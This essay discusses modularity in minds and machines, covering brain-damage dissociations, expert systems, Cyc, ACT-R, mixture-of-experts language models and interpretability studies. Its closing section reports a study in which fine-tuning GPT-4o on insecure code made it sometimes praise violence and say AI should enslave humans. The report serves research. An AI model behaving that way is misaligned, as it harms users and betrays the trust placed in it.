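Some patients lose much of what they know about one category of things. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described J.B.R., who had recovered from a brain infection. He could identify about 90 per cent of pictured inanimate objects but only about 6 per cent of living things. Other patients have more trouble with artefacts, so the two kinds of case form a double dissociation.

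Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued in 1998 that evolution has given us separate systems for knowledge of animals, of plants and perhaps of artefacts. Their patient E.W. had difficulty with animals after a stroke, but not with fruit, vegetables or tools. She could name fewer than half of the animals in one set of pictures but nearly all the other objects, though Caramazza and Shelton had matched the two groups for familiarity and visual complexity. She was also poor at judging what animals look like and what they do.

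Martha Farah and James McClelland had shown in 1991 that such deficits could arise in a system with no divisions between categories. They trained a small neural network whose store of knowledge had separate units for visual and functional features, based on dictionary definitions. Living things had nearly eight visual features for each functional one, while artefacts had a more even mixture. The network did worse with living things when Farah and McClelland removed visual units, and worse with artefacts when they removed functional units. Someone who saw only these results might have wrongly inferred that the network stored the two categories separately.

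Lorraine Tyler and Helen Moss later proposed a single distributed store without even this division. They argued that features that regularly occur together support one another, so damage is less likely to destroy them. Legs and eyes occur together in most animals, but a tiger's stripes have few such connections. A tool's distinctive features are often closely tied to its use, as a blade is to cutting. A patient with moderate damage might therefore still recognise a knife and know that a tiger is an animal, but be unable to tell the tiger from a lion.

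E.W. is hard for both alternatives to explain, because she had no trouble with fruit and vegetables, which also depend heavily on appearance and share many features. Her pattern favours some specialisation for animals. But even if Caramazza and Shelton are right, losing knowledge about animals is different from being unable to use other knowledge when thinking about them. Before their illnesses, these patients could presumably work out whether a horse would fit through a doorway, which requires information about both an animal and an artefact.

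### A network for hard problems

The multiple-demand network, which covers parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, is involved in thinking about many subjects. It becomes active during many kinds of demanding task, which Fedorenko and colleagues say include working memory, unfamiliar problems, arithmetic, logic and understanding computer code. It also overlaps with the areas that Fischer and colleagues identified for intuitive physics, so those areas may not be devoted to physics alone.

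This network is the most plausible neural candidate for the general process that Fodor expected. But it is less general than he supposed central processes to be, since Fedorenko and colleagues report that it doesn't respond to social reasoning. It could also work on many subjects while using very little information about each. John Duncan, who gave the network its name, thinks it divides complicated tasks into steps and concentrates on what each step needs. If so, it may be unspecialised but have access to only a few items from other networks at any moment. That would be closer to McClamrock's view than to Fodor's. But if it can retrieve any item from the other networks, the only limit is on how much it can use at once.

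### Following a message through the brain

To test encapsulation directly, researchers would have to find out what information reaches a network as well as when the network is active. Casto and colleagues argue that neuroscientists now have the methods to study what information the language network sends to other parts of the brain. They recommend locating each network in each participant, so that results from different people and studies concern the same functional areas. An experiment on encapsulation could locate the theory of mind and physics networks in this way, then test what information passes from the first to the second.

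Participants might judge whether a shelf will hold a closed box. In one condition, Maria, who packed the box, tells them it is heavy. In another, they learn that it is full of books. Two further conditions give similar evidence that the box is light. If the physics network receives only a short message about weight, a program trained on the network's activity should be able to tell heavy boxes from light ones, but not whether the evidence was Maria's word or the contents of the box.

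Failing to find the reason in the physics network would not show that the network lacks access to it, because the network might simply have no use for it. So the experimenters would next make the reason relevant by revealing that Maria always exaggerates. On McClamrock's account, signs of her unreliability should appear in the theory of mind network, which should then send a corrected weight to the physics network. The weight represented in the physics network should change, but her unreliability itself should never appear there. fMRI is too slow to establish this order reliably, but electrodes already implanted in some epilepsy patients to locate the source of their seizures can record activity on a scale of milliseconds.

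Experimenters could also use a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt the theory of mind network. If that network has to send the correction to the physics network, a pulse just after participants hear about Maria should leave them treating the box as heavy. The same pulse should have no effect if it comes after the correction has reached the physics network, or if participants learn instead that the books are hollow. If the physics network can access information about Maria's reliability directly, the disruption should matter much less, unless that information is stored in the theory of mind network.

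The hardest part would be showing that information was absent from the physics network, since recordings capture only some of a network's activity. The experimenters would need to show that their method could detect equally subtle details there, such as whether the box was made of wood or cardboard. If it could, but repeatedly failed to detect Maria's unreliability even when that was the only reason to change the answer, the network would probably be encapsulated from what the person knew about Maria. If the method detected her unreliability there, and that information affected the judgement before any corrected weight arrived, the network would be specialised for physics but not encapsulated.

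## Artificial systems built from separate domains: limited flow or different format

McClamrock and one of Fodor's critics differed on whether subsystems are isolated from each other because they use different formats or because little information passes between them. Programmers have built many systems out of separate domains, and these systems bear on the question. An investigator can read a program's code to find out whether a piece of information ever reached a particular subsystem, whereas it is hard to show that it never reached a particular network in someone's brain.

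The format of a representation is the kind of code it uses. A photograph and a written inventory may describe the same kitchen, but the photograph is image-like and the inventory is sentence-like. McClamrock attributes the isolation of domains to the limited flow of information between them, so two domains with the same format would be as isolated as two with different formats if equally little information passed between them.

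He needs this answer because beliefs about coffee and beliefs about politics seem to share a format. If a difference in format were the only thing that could isolate subsystems, conceptual domains would probably not be isolated.

### Caplan's alternative

In his 1985 commentary on Fodor, David Caplan argued that if the systems for perception and language are encapsulated, the cause is the nature of the representations they compute, not a special restriction on their processing. One of his examples was how people fill in a missing speech sound, as when a listener hears "wheel" in a sentence about an axle. Her knowledge of cars can make that word more likely, but it doesn't bear directly on the missing sound, so it can affect what she hears only through the word.

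So, as in Caplan's example about grammar, the process may appear encapsulated because almost none of her knowledge is in a form that could help to identify a sound, even though nothing keeps that knowledge out. Caplan admitted that this was a much weaker kind of modularity than Fodor's, but thought it "strong enough to allow a lot of psychology to be done".

The two answers make different predictions about beliefs that bear directly on what a system is computing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, a viewer who believes the lines are equal still sees them as different lengths, which suggests that her belief does not reach her visual system.

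Caplan could reply that the belief is sentence-like and that vision represents length in some other code. He would then have to explain why the mind doesn't translate this belief, when it seems to translate the belief someone forms on hearing that a picture shows a Dalmatian. A limit on what gets translated is a limit on flow, so this reply would bring him closer to McClamrock.

### The border between seeing and thinking

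Philosophers have recently had a similar dispute about what separates perception from thought. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block argues that they use different kinds of representation. He holds that perception is always iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. Roughly, a representation is iconic if its parts represent parts of the scene, as one corner of a photograph shows one corner of a room. Thought can also use images, but it typically combines concepts into something that can be true or false. Block accepts that thought sometimes influences perception, so the distinction he draws doesn't depend on encapsulation.

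E. J. Green instead defends an architectural account. Green also allows beliefs to influence perception, but holds that perceptual processes can compute only a limited range of dimensions, such as colour, size and motion, while thought has no such limit. On this account, believing that a violin is very old might make someone see its varnish as slightly darker than it is, but no belief could make their visual system compute the violin's price.

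One objection to Block is that perception may use more than one format. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that the representations we use to keep track of a moving object are more like lists of its features than like pictures. If so, format can change within perception, and a change of format does not mark where perception ends. Green's account avoids this objection because it restricts the kind of information that perception can use. It also differs from McClamrock's account, which restricts the amount.

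Neither account explains how conceptual domains could be separate. Block describes a difference between seeing and thinking, but the woman's beliefs about shopping and politics both fall under thinking. Green places no limit on the dimensions that thought can use. McClamrock's domains would need some other kind of boundary, and limited flow is the obvious candidate.

### Changing one without the other

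In people, format and flow are hard to tell apart because they probably change in the same places. Where vision passes its results to thought, the code may change and the amount of information may fall sharply. Programmers can vary the two independently, and it is easy to find or imagine a system of each kind:

| | Little information passes | Information passes freely |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | Two medical programs in the same rule language, each with its own rules and no link to the other | One program in which every rule can use every stored fact |
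| Different formats | A car park camera that reads a number plate from a photograph and sends only the characters to a payment program | A web-page editor that displays code beside the finished page and updates each when the other changes |

The subsystems are isolated only in the two left-hand cells. The payment program has no access to the colour of the car because the camera sends it only a few characters. If the camera also sent a detailed written description of every car, the two programs would be much less isolated, even though the message would still be in characters. In the web-page editor, the code and the picture have different formats but are not isolated, because the program translates every change.

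Format can still affect isolation indirectly, because some codes are unsuitable for some kinds of information. A photograph can show a car, but on its own it can't express the thought that the car will leave tomorrow unless it rains. If a designer let two subsystems exchange only photographs, that would restrict what one could learn from the other, however many photographs they exchanged. So even if McClamrock is right that certain parts of the mind are isolated because little information passes between them, Caplan may be right that differences in format explain why so little passes.

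### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists helped to write. Fodor dismissed expert systems along with scripts, but in 1989 McClamrock thought their recent successes were significant and urged researchers to press on despite philosophers' objections. He noted that the data an expert system deals with usually come from a single domain, chosen more or less in advance.

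One of the best known expert systems was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It had several hundred rules. One rule was that if an organism reacts to a certain stain, is round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 (the maximum is 1) that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions to the facts they required, and prompted the doctor for any fact it could not derive.

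In an evaluation published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without being told which ones came from MYCIN. They rated MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65 per cent of the time. The figures for five members of the Stanford medical faculty ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent.

Isolation made such a program easier to build. Specialists could check a few hundred rules one by one, and MYCIN could display the rules behind any conclusion that a doctor doubted. The Stanford researchers also removed the rules about infections, kept the general program that applied them, and added rules for interpreting lung function tests to produce PUFF. Like the medical programs in the table, MYCIN and PUFF had the same format but no access to each other's rules.

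The same isolation led to absurd mistakes outside a program's domain. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the treatment ended. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, given a description of a rusty car, diagnoses measles.

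These mistakes differ from most mistakes people make in reasoning experiments. Many people who neglect the number of green cabs will use a similar figure if the wording makes it seem relevant. MYCIN could not have taken a cholera patient's loss of fluid into account under any wording, because it had no rules about fluid loss.

Expert systems also lacked the messages that McClamrock's argument depends on. A doctor had to suspect an infection, decide that MYCIN was the right program to consult, and describe the patient in terms it accepted. If the patient also had a lung disease, she had to consult PUFF separately and work out what the two results meant together, so she was solving the selection problem herself. The success of expert systems therefore shows that an isolated domain can do well on problems someone has picked for it, but this success is weak evidence that a collection of such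 domains could think.

### Cyc

Lenat thought expert systems failed in this way because they had no common sense to fall back on. In 1984 he began the Cyc project to supply it. His team wrote millions of statements about everyday life in a single logical language, including many that no encyclopedia would contain, such as that dead people stay dead.

Keeping such a large collection consistent proved impractical. For example, the statement that there are no vampires conflicts with the statement that Dracula is a vampire, although both are useful. The team therefore divided the collection into microtheories, sets of statements that share assumptions. Each microtheory is supposed to be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other.

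In Cyc's notation, *ist(c, p)* means that the statement *p* is true in the context *c*. These two assertions are therefore compatible:

- *ist(RealWorld, there are no vampires)*
- *ist(DraculaNovel, Dracula is a vampire)*

A statement can pass from one microtheory to another in two ways. A specialised microtheory inherits everything in the more general ones above it, so one about hospitals might inherit statements about buildings. Otherwise, someone has to write a lifting rule that specifies when a statement true in one context is also true in another.

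The woman with the coffee could have separate microtheories for shopping, people and politics. Two lifting rules would connect them:

1. *If ist(Shopping, he bought brand X), then ist(People, he bought brand X).*
2. *If ist(People, he is unreliable), then ist(Politics, he is unreliable).*

The people microtheory contains the information about the boycott, which lets the system derive "he is unreliable" from "he bought brand X". The answer to a query about voting in the politics microtheory then depends on the coffee, although that microtheory contains nothing about coffee. If a programmer deletes the first lifting rule, the answer no longer depends on the coffee. The deletion changes only the flow of information between microtheories. All three still use the same language, and every statement about the purchase is still in storage.

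Among built systems, the microtheories introduced by Lenat's team offer the clearest support for McClamrock's claim about format. They show that limiting the flow of information between domains can isolate them even when they share a code. They are not evidence that human concepts are organised this way, because the team introduced them to make a huge collection of statements manageable, not to explain experiments on people.

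Cyc also differs from the narrow channels that McClamrock had in mind because it restricts which statements can pass between microtheories, not how many can pass at once. An inheritance link gives the microtheory about hospitals access to everything in the one about buildings, however large that is, but gives the buildings microtheory no access to the hospital one. A microtheory that inherits from many others might have access to almost everything in Cyc.

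Programmers also have to anticipate which lifting rules the system will need. The first rule above depends on someone having realised that a purchase may reveal something about the buyer. A broader rule might carry every statement about what a person does into the people microtheory, but it would also bring in the price he paid and the time he left the shop. When a doctor used MYCIN, a person selected the information each time, whereas in Cyc a programmer selects it in advance for whole classes of statement.

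### ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed ACT-R as both a theory of the human mind and a program. Researchers use it to build models of particular tasks, such as doing algebra or dialling a telephone while driving, and compare the models' errors and timing with people's.

ACT-R has separate modules for seeing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of goals, among others. Each communicates with the rest of the system through a buffer that can hold only one chunk at a time. A chunk is a small set of labelled slots with a value in each, such as "object: tin, brand: X". All modules exchange information in this form, however they work internally.

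Another module contains rules that say what to do when the buffers hold certain chunks. These rules have access to the buffers but not to the rest of the other modules' contents. Normally only one rule can operate at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. A simple model of the woman with the coffee might go through these steps:

1. The visual buffer holds "object: tin, brand: X", and the goal buffer holds "task: judge, person: companion".
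2. A rule that matches both chunks sends memory a request for a fact about brand X.
3. Memory puts one chunk in its own buffer: "action: boycott, brand: X, by: good people".
4. Another rule matches this chunk and the goal, and changes the goal chunk to include "trust: low".

Memory may contain thousands of facts about coffee, but the rule in step 4 has access to only one of them. Which one memory supplies depends on a quantity called activation. In simplified form, the activation of a chunk is

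*A = B + S*,

where *B* is higher if the person has used the chunk often or recently, and *S* is the support it gets from related items in the buffers. The probability that the chunk is active enough to retrieve is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^((t − A)/s))*,

where *t* is a threshold and *s* measures random variation. Suppose that for the fact about the boycott *B* is −0.4, the threshold is 0 and *s* is 0.4. With no support from the buffers, the probability of retrieving it is about 27 per cent. If the brand name in a buffer adds 1.0 to its activation, the probability rises to about 82 per cent.

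The rules cannot access these activation values and receive only a chunk or a signal that retrieval has failed. So ACT-R combines a common format with very narrow channels, and its models reproduce many details of human performance.

However, ACT-R's modules correspond to jobs such as seeing and remembering, not to subjects such as shopping and politics. Everything the woman believes goes into the same memory, where any chunk can compete for retrieval. The rules receive little at a time, but by sending one request after another they can eventually reach almost anything she knows. Fodor could accept that ACT-R has buffers and still say that its search through memory is holistic. McClamrock can cite ACT-R as a working example of limited flow, but not between conceptual domains.

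### A language model with four experts

Some language models contain groups of components called experts, and a router that selects which of them will process each token (a word or part of a word). An expert need not specialize in a subject. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Mixtral's router distributed tokens among its experts in very similar ways for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles. The form of the text seemed to matter more than its subject. In computer code, for instance, the router always sent indentation to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

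AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026), set out to make experts that do correspond to domains. They made four copies of each layer of an existing language model, one for each expert. The language, logic and social experts correspond to the brain's language, multiple-demand and theory of mind networks. The fourth expert, for knowledge of the world, corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember, daydream or imagine future events. At each layer, the router sends each token to one expert.

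Training had three stages:

1. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning. Another AI model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should process it.
2. They kept the experts fixed and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole system on about 939,000 general examples, with the router now assigning the tokens.

The last stage involved far more training than the other two, yet the experts largely kept their specialities. The router sent arithmetic mainly to the logic expert and questions about feelings mainly to the social expert. Across 1,000 short sentences, the router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence concerned someone's mental state.

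AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their model with an undivided one and with one whose experts had no assigned domains, after training all three on the same data. These are the percentages of correct answers for versions based on a model with three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

| Test | Undivided | Experts without assigned domains | Four domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
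| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| Harder mathematics problems (Minerva) | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their model matches or outperforms comparable ones. This is fair if the comparison is with experts that have no assigned domains. However, the undivided model did better on all four tests, though its lead on the school problems was within the margin of error. In versions built on a model with one billion parameters, the domain experts were ahead on the exam questions, by 31.2 to 29.7 per cent, and slightly behind on the other three tests. So the division reduced accuracy little, if at all, but did not clearly improve it. The model with domain experts resembled people more closely than the other two on a set of tasks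 from psychology experiments.

To test whether the experts did different jobs, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed them one at a time. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on both mathematics tests, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Removing the language expert greatly lowered scores on most tests. Other results showed a less clear division. In an earlier version of the study, for example, removing the world expert also substantially reduced scores on social reasoning tasks.

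Like the dissociations in patients with brain damage, these results are evidence of specialisation. The logic expert is nevertheless not a module in Fodor's sense, because an expert processing a token can draw on all the earlier tokens in the text, including those that went to other experts. If a passage mentions a boycott at the beginning and a vote at the end, the expert that processes the vote can use the information about the boycott. All the experts also work on the same kind of representation, long lists of numbers. The model's parts are therefore specialised even though they share a format and information flows freely between them.

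A modified version could test McClamrock's proposal more directly. Each expert would have access only to the tokens it had processed itself and a short summary from each of the others. By shortening the summaries and measuring how far the scores fell, researchers could estimate how much information the domains need to exchange. The estimate would apply only to this model and these tests, but it would put a figure on an amount McClamrock left unspecified. Han and colleagues found specialisation in language models without built-in experts, but it would be harder to know which channels to narrow in those models.

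Because AlKhamissi and colleagues had assigned a domain to each expert, they could also check the methods that neuroscientists use to locate networks in the brain. They gave the model contrasting materials of the kind used in brain imaging and looked for the units that responded most selectively. The test for the multiple-demand network mostly picked out the logic expert, as expected. The test for the language network picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for the theory of mind network was poor at finding the social expert, perhaps because it used only 10 pairs of items, compared with 240 for language. Alternatively, some of the model's social reasoning may have moved to other experts in the last stage of training, which would make the designers' label misleading.

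## Trained neural networks and what modularity does for interpretability

The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners has a domain assigned to each expert by design. Most language models have no such divisions built in, so if they have specialised parts, training must have produced them. Researchers can also study these models much more closely than brains, because they can record every unit, change any of them and run the same sentence again. Trained networks are therefore well suited to testing whether thinking about many subjects divides into parts, and whether finding those parts improves interpretability, which is how well an investigator can explain a system's behaviour from its internal parts and their interactions.

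### Six models and 46 tasks

Han and colleagues studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. All six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, each the domain of a different network in the human brain. The language tasks were mostly about grammar, and the formal ones included arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. The model might have to say whether an iron chain sinks in a physical task, or how someone feels after winning a competition in a social one.

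Each of these models contains between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind Han and colleagues examined. A neuron here is a unit that computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. To find the neurons that mattered for a task, they used attribution patching:

1. Write two versions of a problem with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The answers are 3 and 1.
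2. Run the model on both versions and record each neuron's activation just before the answer.
3. Calculate the gradient for each neuron, which is how much the model's preference for 3 over 1 would change if that neuron's activation rose slightly.
4. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.
5. Add up the results over all the problems in the task, and keep the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest totals.

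The score for one neuron on one problem is therefore

*score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient*.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first version and 0.5 on the second, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron's activation might drop from 5.0 to 1.0, but with a gradient of zero. That neuron responds strongly to the change in the problem, but its activation doesn't affect the answer, so its score is zero.

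Measuring each neuron's effect exactly would require replacing one activation at a time and rerunning the model, more than a million times for each problem. Attribution patching estimates all these effects together, but it assumes that an effect grows in proportion to the change in activation, so the estimate will be wrong if the effect levels off.

Han and colleagues then measured the overlap between the lists for each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. If each list contained 1,000 neurons out of a million, two tasks from the same domain would share about 229, two from different domains about 58, and two random lists about one. Different domains therefore use largely different neurons, but they share far more than they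 would by chance.

Because the scores are estimates, Han and colleagues also tested the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task, such as addition, and replaced their activations while the model did a different task, such as predicting what a program prints. The replacement values came from the alternative version of the second task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 if they did not:

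| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has the largest effect and supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, which raises the average. If the four domains were weighted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points. The effect for social reasoning is in the same direction as the others but is not statistically significant.

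The size of the losses also depends on the replacement values, which push the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used each neuron's average activation instead in one model, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, though it was still much larger than the loss in other domains.

The division becomes less sharp if we include more neurons. With the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. In the one model tested this way, replacing the larger set lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 in the others. So much of the processing specific to each domain depends on a small group of neurons, and a larger group contributes to several domains.

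### Could the tasks have produced the division?

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Social tasks mention people and feelings, for example, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. The same neurons might respond to these words whether or not those neurons do any reasoning.

One reply draws on results from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks, getting both versions of a problem right 77 per cent of the time. On the three kinds of reasoning it scored only 3 to 9 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 and found a division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the kinds of reasoning.

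This makes it unlikely that the wording of the tasks alone produced the division in the larger models. But GPT-2 is a limited comparison, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions of a problem may have no reasoning for the method to find. A better comparison would be a model that solves the problems with unspecialised neurons, if one exists.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording and meaning, and measured how well each grouping matched the four domains. On their scale, a perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping about 0. The grouping based on shared neurons scored 0.78. The best grouping based on meaning, which used a program trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored 0.39.

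In a further analysis, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than their similarity in meaning would predict. However, the effect of sharing a domain was much smaller after controlling for similarity between whole sentences than after controlling only for shared vocabulary, so part of the overlap between tasks may reflect their subject matter.

The kind of answer might matter too, because the method looks at neurons just before the model answers. Most arithmetic problems end in a number, and some of the shared neurons may simply help produce numbers. This can't fully explain the shared neurons, since the formal tasks also include logic problems with "yes" or "no" answers. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have the model answer social and physical questions with numbers, for example by choosing from a numbered list.

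As with brain networks, specialisation doesn't establish encapsulation. Han and colleagues' ablations don't show what information the neurons can receive, and a model can solve nearly all the tasks using information from only one domain. A model doing addition would not use its representations of people's feelings, whether or not it had access to them.

The design of these models makes strict encapsulation unlikely. They are transformers, in which each component adds its output to a running total that all later components receive. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) therefore treats every component as connected to every later one. Training may leave many of these connections with little effect, but the design closes none of them. Han and colleagues point out that language models would be good for studying how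 one specialised system sends information to another, and leave this to future work.

### Earlier results were less clear

Two earlier studies found weaker evidence of specialisation. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method from brain imaging and selected the units that responded most differently to sentences and to lists of invented words. Disabling them severely damaged the models' language. They also used contrasting materials to select units for demanding tasks and for reasoning about other minds. Disabling these units affected scores on tests of mathematics and theory of mind in some models but not others.

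Hanna and colleagues question even the result for language. The selection method favours units with large activations, and some units in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even recording these activations less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Setting such units to zero might therefore damage language only because it disrupts the whole model.

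A useful check is to disable other units for comparison. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares the effect of disabling the selected units with that of disabling random units and the units least active during the task. If disabling either comparison set impaired performance as much, the test would not show that the task depends especially on the selected units.

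Hanna and colleagues used a different method. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to perform a task. To test one, they ran the model on a problem but gave every connection outside the circuit the activations it would have had on an altered version. If the circuit is complete, the model should still give the original answer. They measured this by

*F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)*,

where *m* is the score of the intact model, *m_0* its score when everything comes from the altered version, and *m_C* its score when only the circuit is intact. If these scores are 0.80, −0.20 and 0.65, then *F* is 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85 per cent of the difference. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached this level.

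They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The other five required knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. On average, even the largest circuit contained only 3 per cent of a model's connections.

The median overlap between the circuits for the five language tasks was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between a language circuit and a reasoning or knowledge circuit. The language circuits should have overlapped heavily if these models had a single language network like the one neuroscientists describe. But the circuits did form two groups by performance, with language circuits and reasoning or knowledge circuits both performing other tasks in their own group better than tasks in the other group.

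Circuits that share few connections could still perform each other's functions if the shared connections were the most important ones. Han and colleagues' results fit this suggestion, since the domains in their models are most distinct among the highest-scoring neurons. At their widest threshold, the overlap within domains was about 1.4 times the overlap across them, close to the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11.

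But Han and colleagues also used larger models, compared neurons instead of connections, and split reasoning into three domains that Hanna and colleagues had grouped together. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters most.

### Modules that no neuron belongs to

All these studies look for modules made of particular neurons or connections. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a network can have separate functions even if every neuron contributes to all of them.

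Suppose a network represents two quantities, *a* and *b*, with two neurons. The first neuron's activation is *a + b*, and the second's is *a − b*. If we disable either neuron, we lose information about both quantities. But half the sum of the activations is *a*, and half their difference is *b*. We can therefore remove *a* and keep *b* by subtracting *a* from both activations.

Saha and colleagues distinguish three kinds of modularity:

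- **Unit-level modularity:** each function has its own set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** the functions become separate if we rotate the axes along which we measure activity. The sum and the difference in the example are at right angles to each other, so a rotation is enough.
- **Linear modularity:** the functions become separate if we also allow axes that are not at right angles. If the two neurons' activations were *a + b* and *b*, no rotation would separate *a* from *b* completely, but we could still recover *a* by subtracting the second activation from the first.

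Each definition includes the one before it. A network with unit-level modularity therefore also has the other two kinds, but the reverse need not be true.

Saha and colleagues tested the definitions on small networks that had each learned 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to choose the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for one set of directions in the network's activity that mattered for the first task and another set that mattered for the second. Then they removed each set and measured the loss on both tasks.

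They summarised the results with an index equal to the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended one. Negative values count as zero. For example, suppose removing the first set lowers performance by 60 points on its own task and 10 on the other, and removing the second lowers it by 50 on its own task and 5 on the other. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The networks were of two kinds, which used different formulas to compute a unit's activation from its input. Earlier researchers had found specialised units in the first kind but not in the second:

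| | First kind (softplus) | Second kind (tanh) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any linear axes | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The second kind would appear to have no modules if we examined only its units. If we looked for double dissociations by damaging one unit or group of units at a time, we could miss a real division of labour.

The mathematics of the four rooms did not favor any one division into parts, but Saha and colleagues have a reason to prefer theirs, because removing one part affects one task and leaves the other nearly intact. They also checked that their method couldn't divide just anything. In another set of networks, the learned axes gave an average index of 0.26, compared with less than 0.001 for random axes with the same amount of stretching. None of the definitions separated tasks that shared most of their computation.

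Their evidence about larger models is weaker. In image-recognition models they separated what a picture shows from its artistic style, and in language models they separated grammar from meaning. But here they tested the parts only by retrieval, such as checking whether the part for meaning grouped a sentence with its paraphrases, and did not remove a part and measure the damage. A model might keep grammar and meaning in separable form without using them separately.

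In one experiment by Saha and colleagues, a network received evidence about both motion and colour and had to report on one or the other. They found a single direction in its activity that closely tracked the strength of the motion, but removing it changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a set of 15 directions chosen for their effect on the task lowered accuracy by about 39 percentage points on motion and less than 4 on colour. The single direction carried information about motion, but an investigator would have been wrong to conclude from this that the network depended on it.

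### Changing one fact or one habit

If any belief can bear on any other, changing one fact in a model should sometimes change its output about others. Researchers have tested this by editing facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) altered a small part of a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model could then apply the new location in differently worded sentences.

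Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that ought to change with it. If an edit gives a man a new son, for example, it should also give his daughter a brother. The methods they tested often changed the edited fact without consistently changing the related ones. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than altering the model's parameters.

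The model can draw the consequence when the prompt states the fact, which suggests that these failures are not evidence that each fact sits in its own encapsulated store. The edit may have changed only one of several places from which the model retrieves related information. The model may have learned "his daughter has no brothers" from separate sentences and never had to derive it from a list of his children. Like the hint about the general, the prompt makes information available for a task in which the model could not use it before.

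Finding where a network stores a fact may not show where to change it. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where a standard method located a fact was a poor guide to which layer would be best to edit. An investigator can therefore correctly identify a part that contributes to an answer and still mispredict the effect of changing it.

Other changes spread much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help and received computer code with security flaws, without a warning. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised violence or said that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model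 almost never did.

The broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. Without that reason, the model seems to have learned something closer to "harm the user" than "write code with security flaws".

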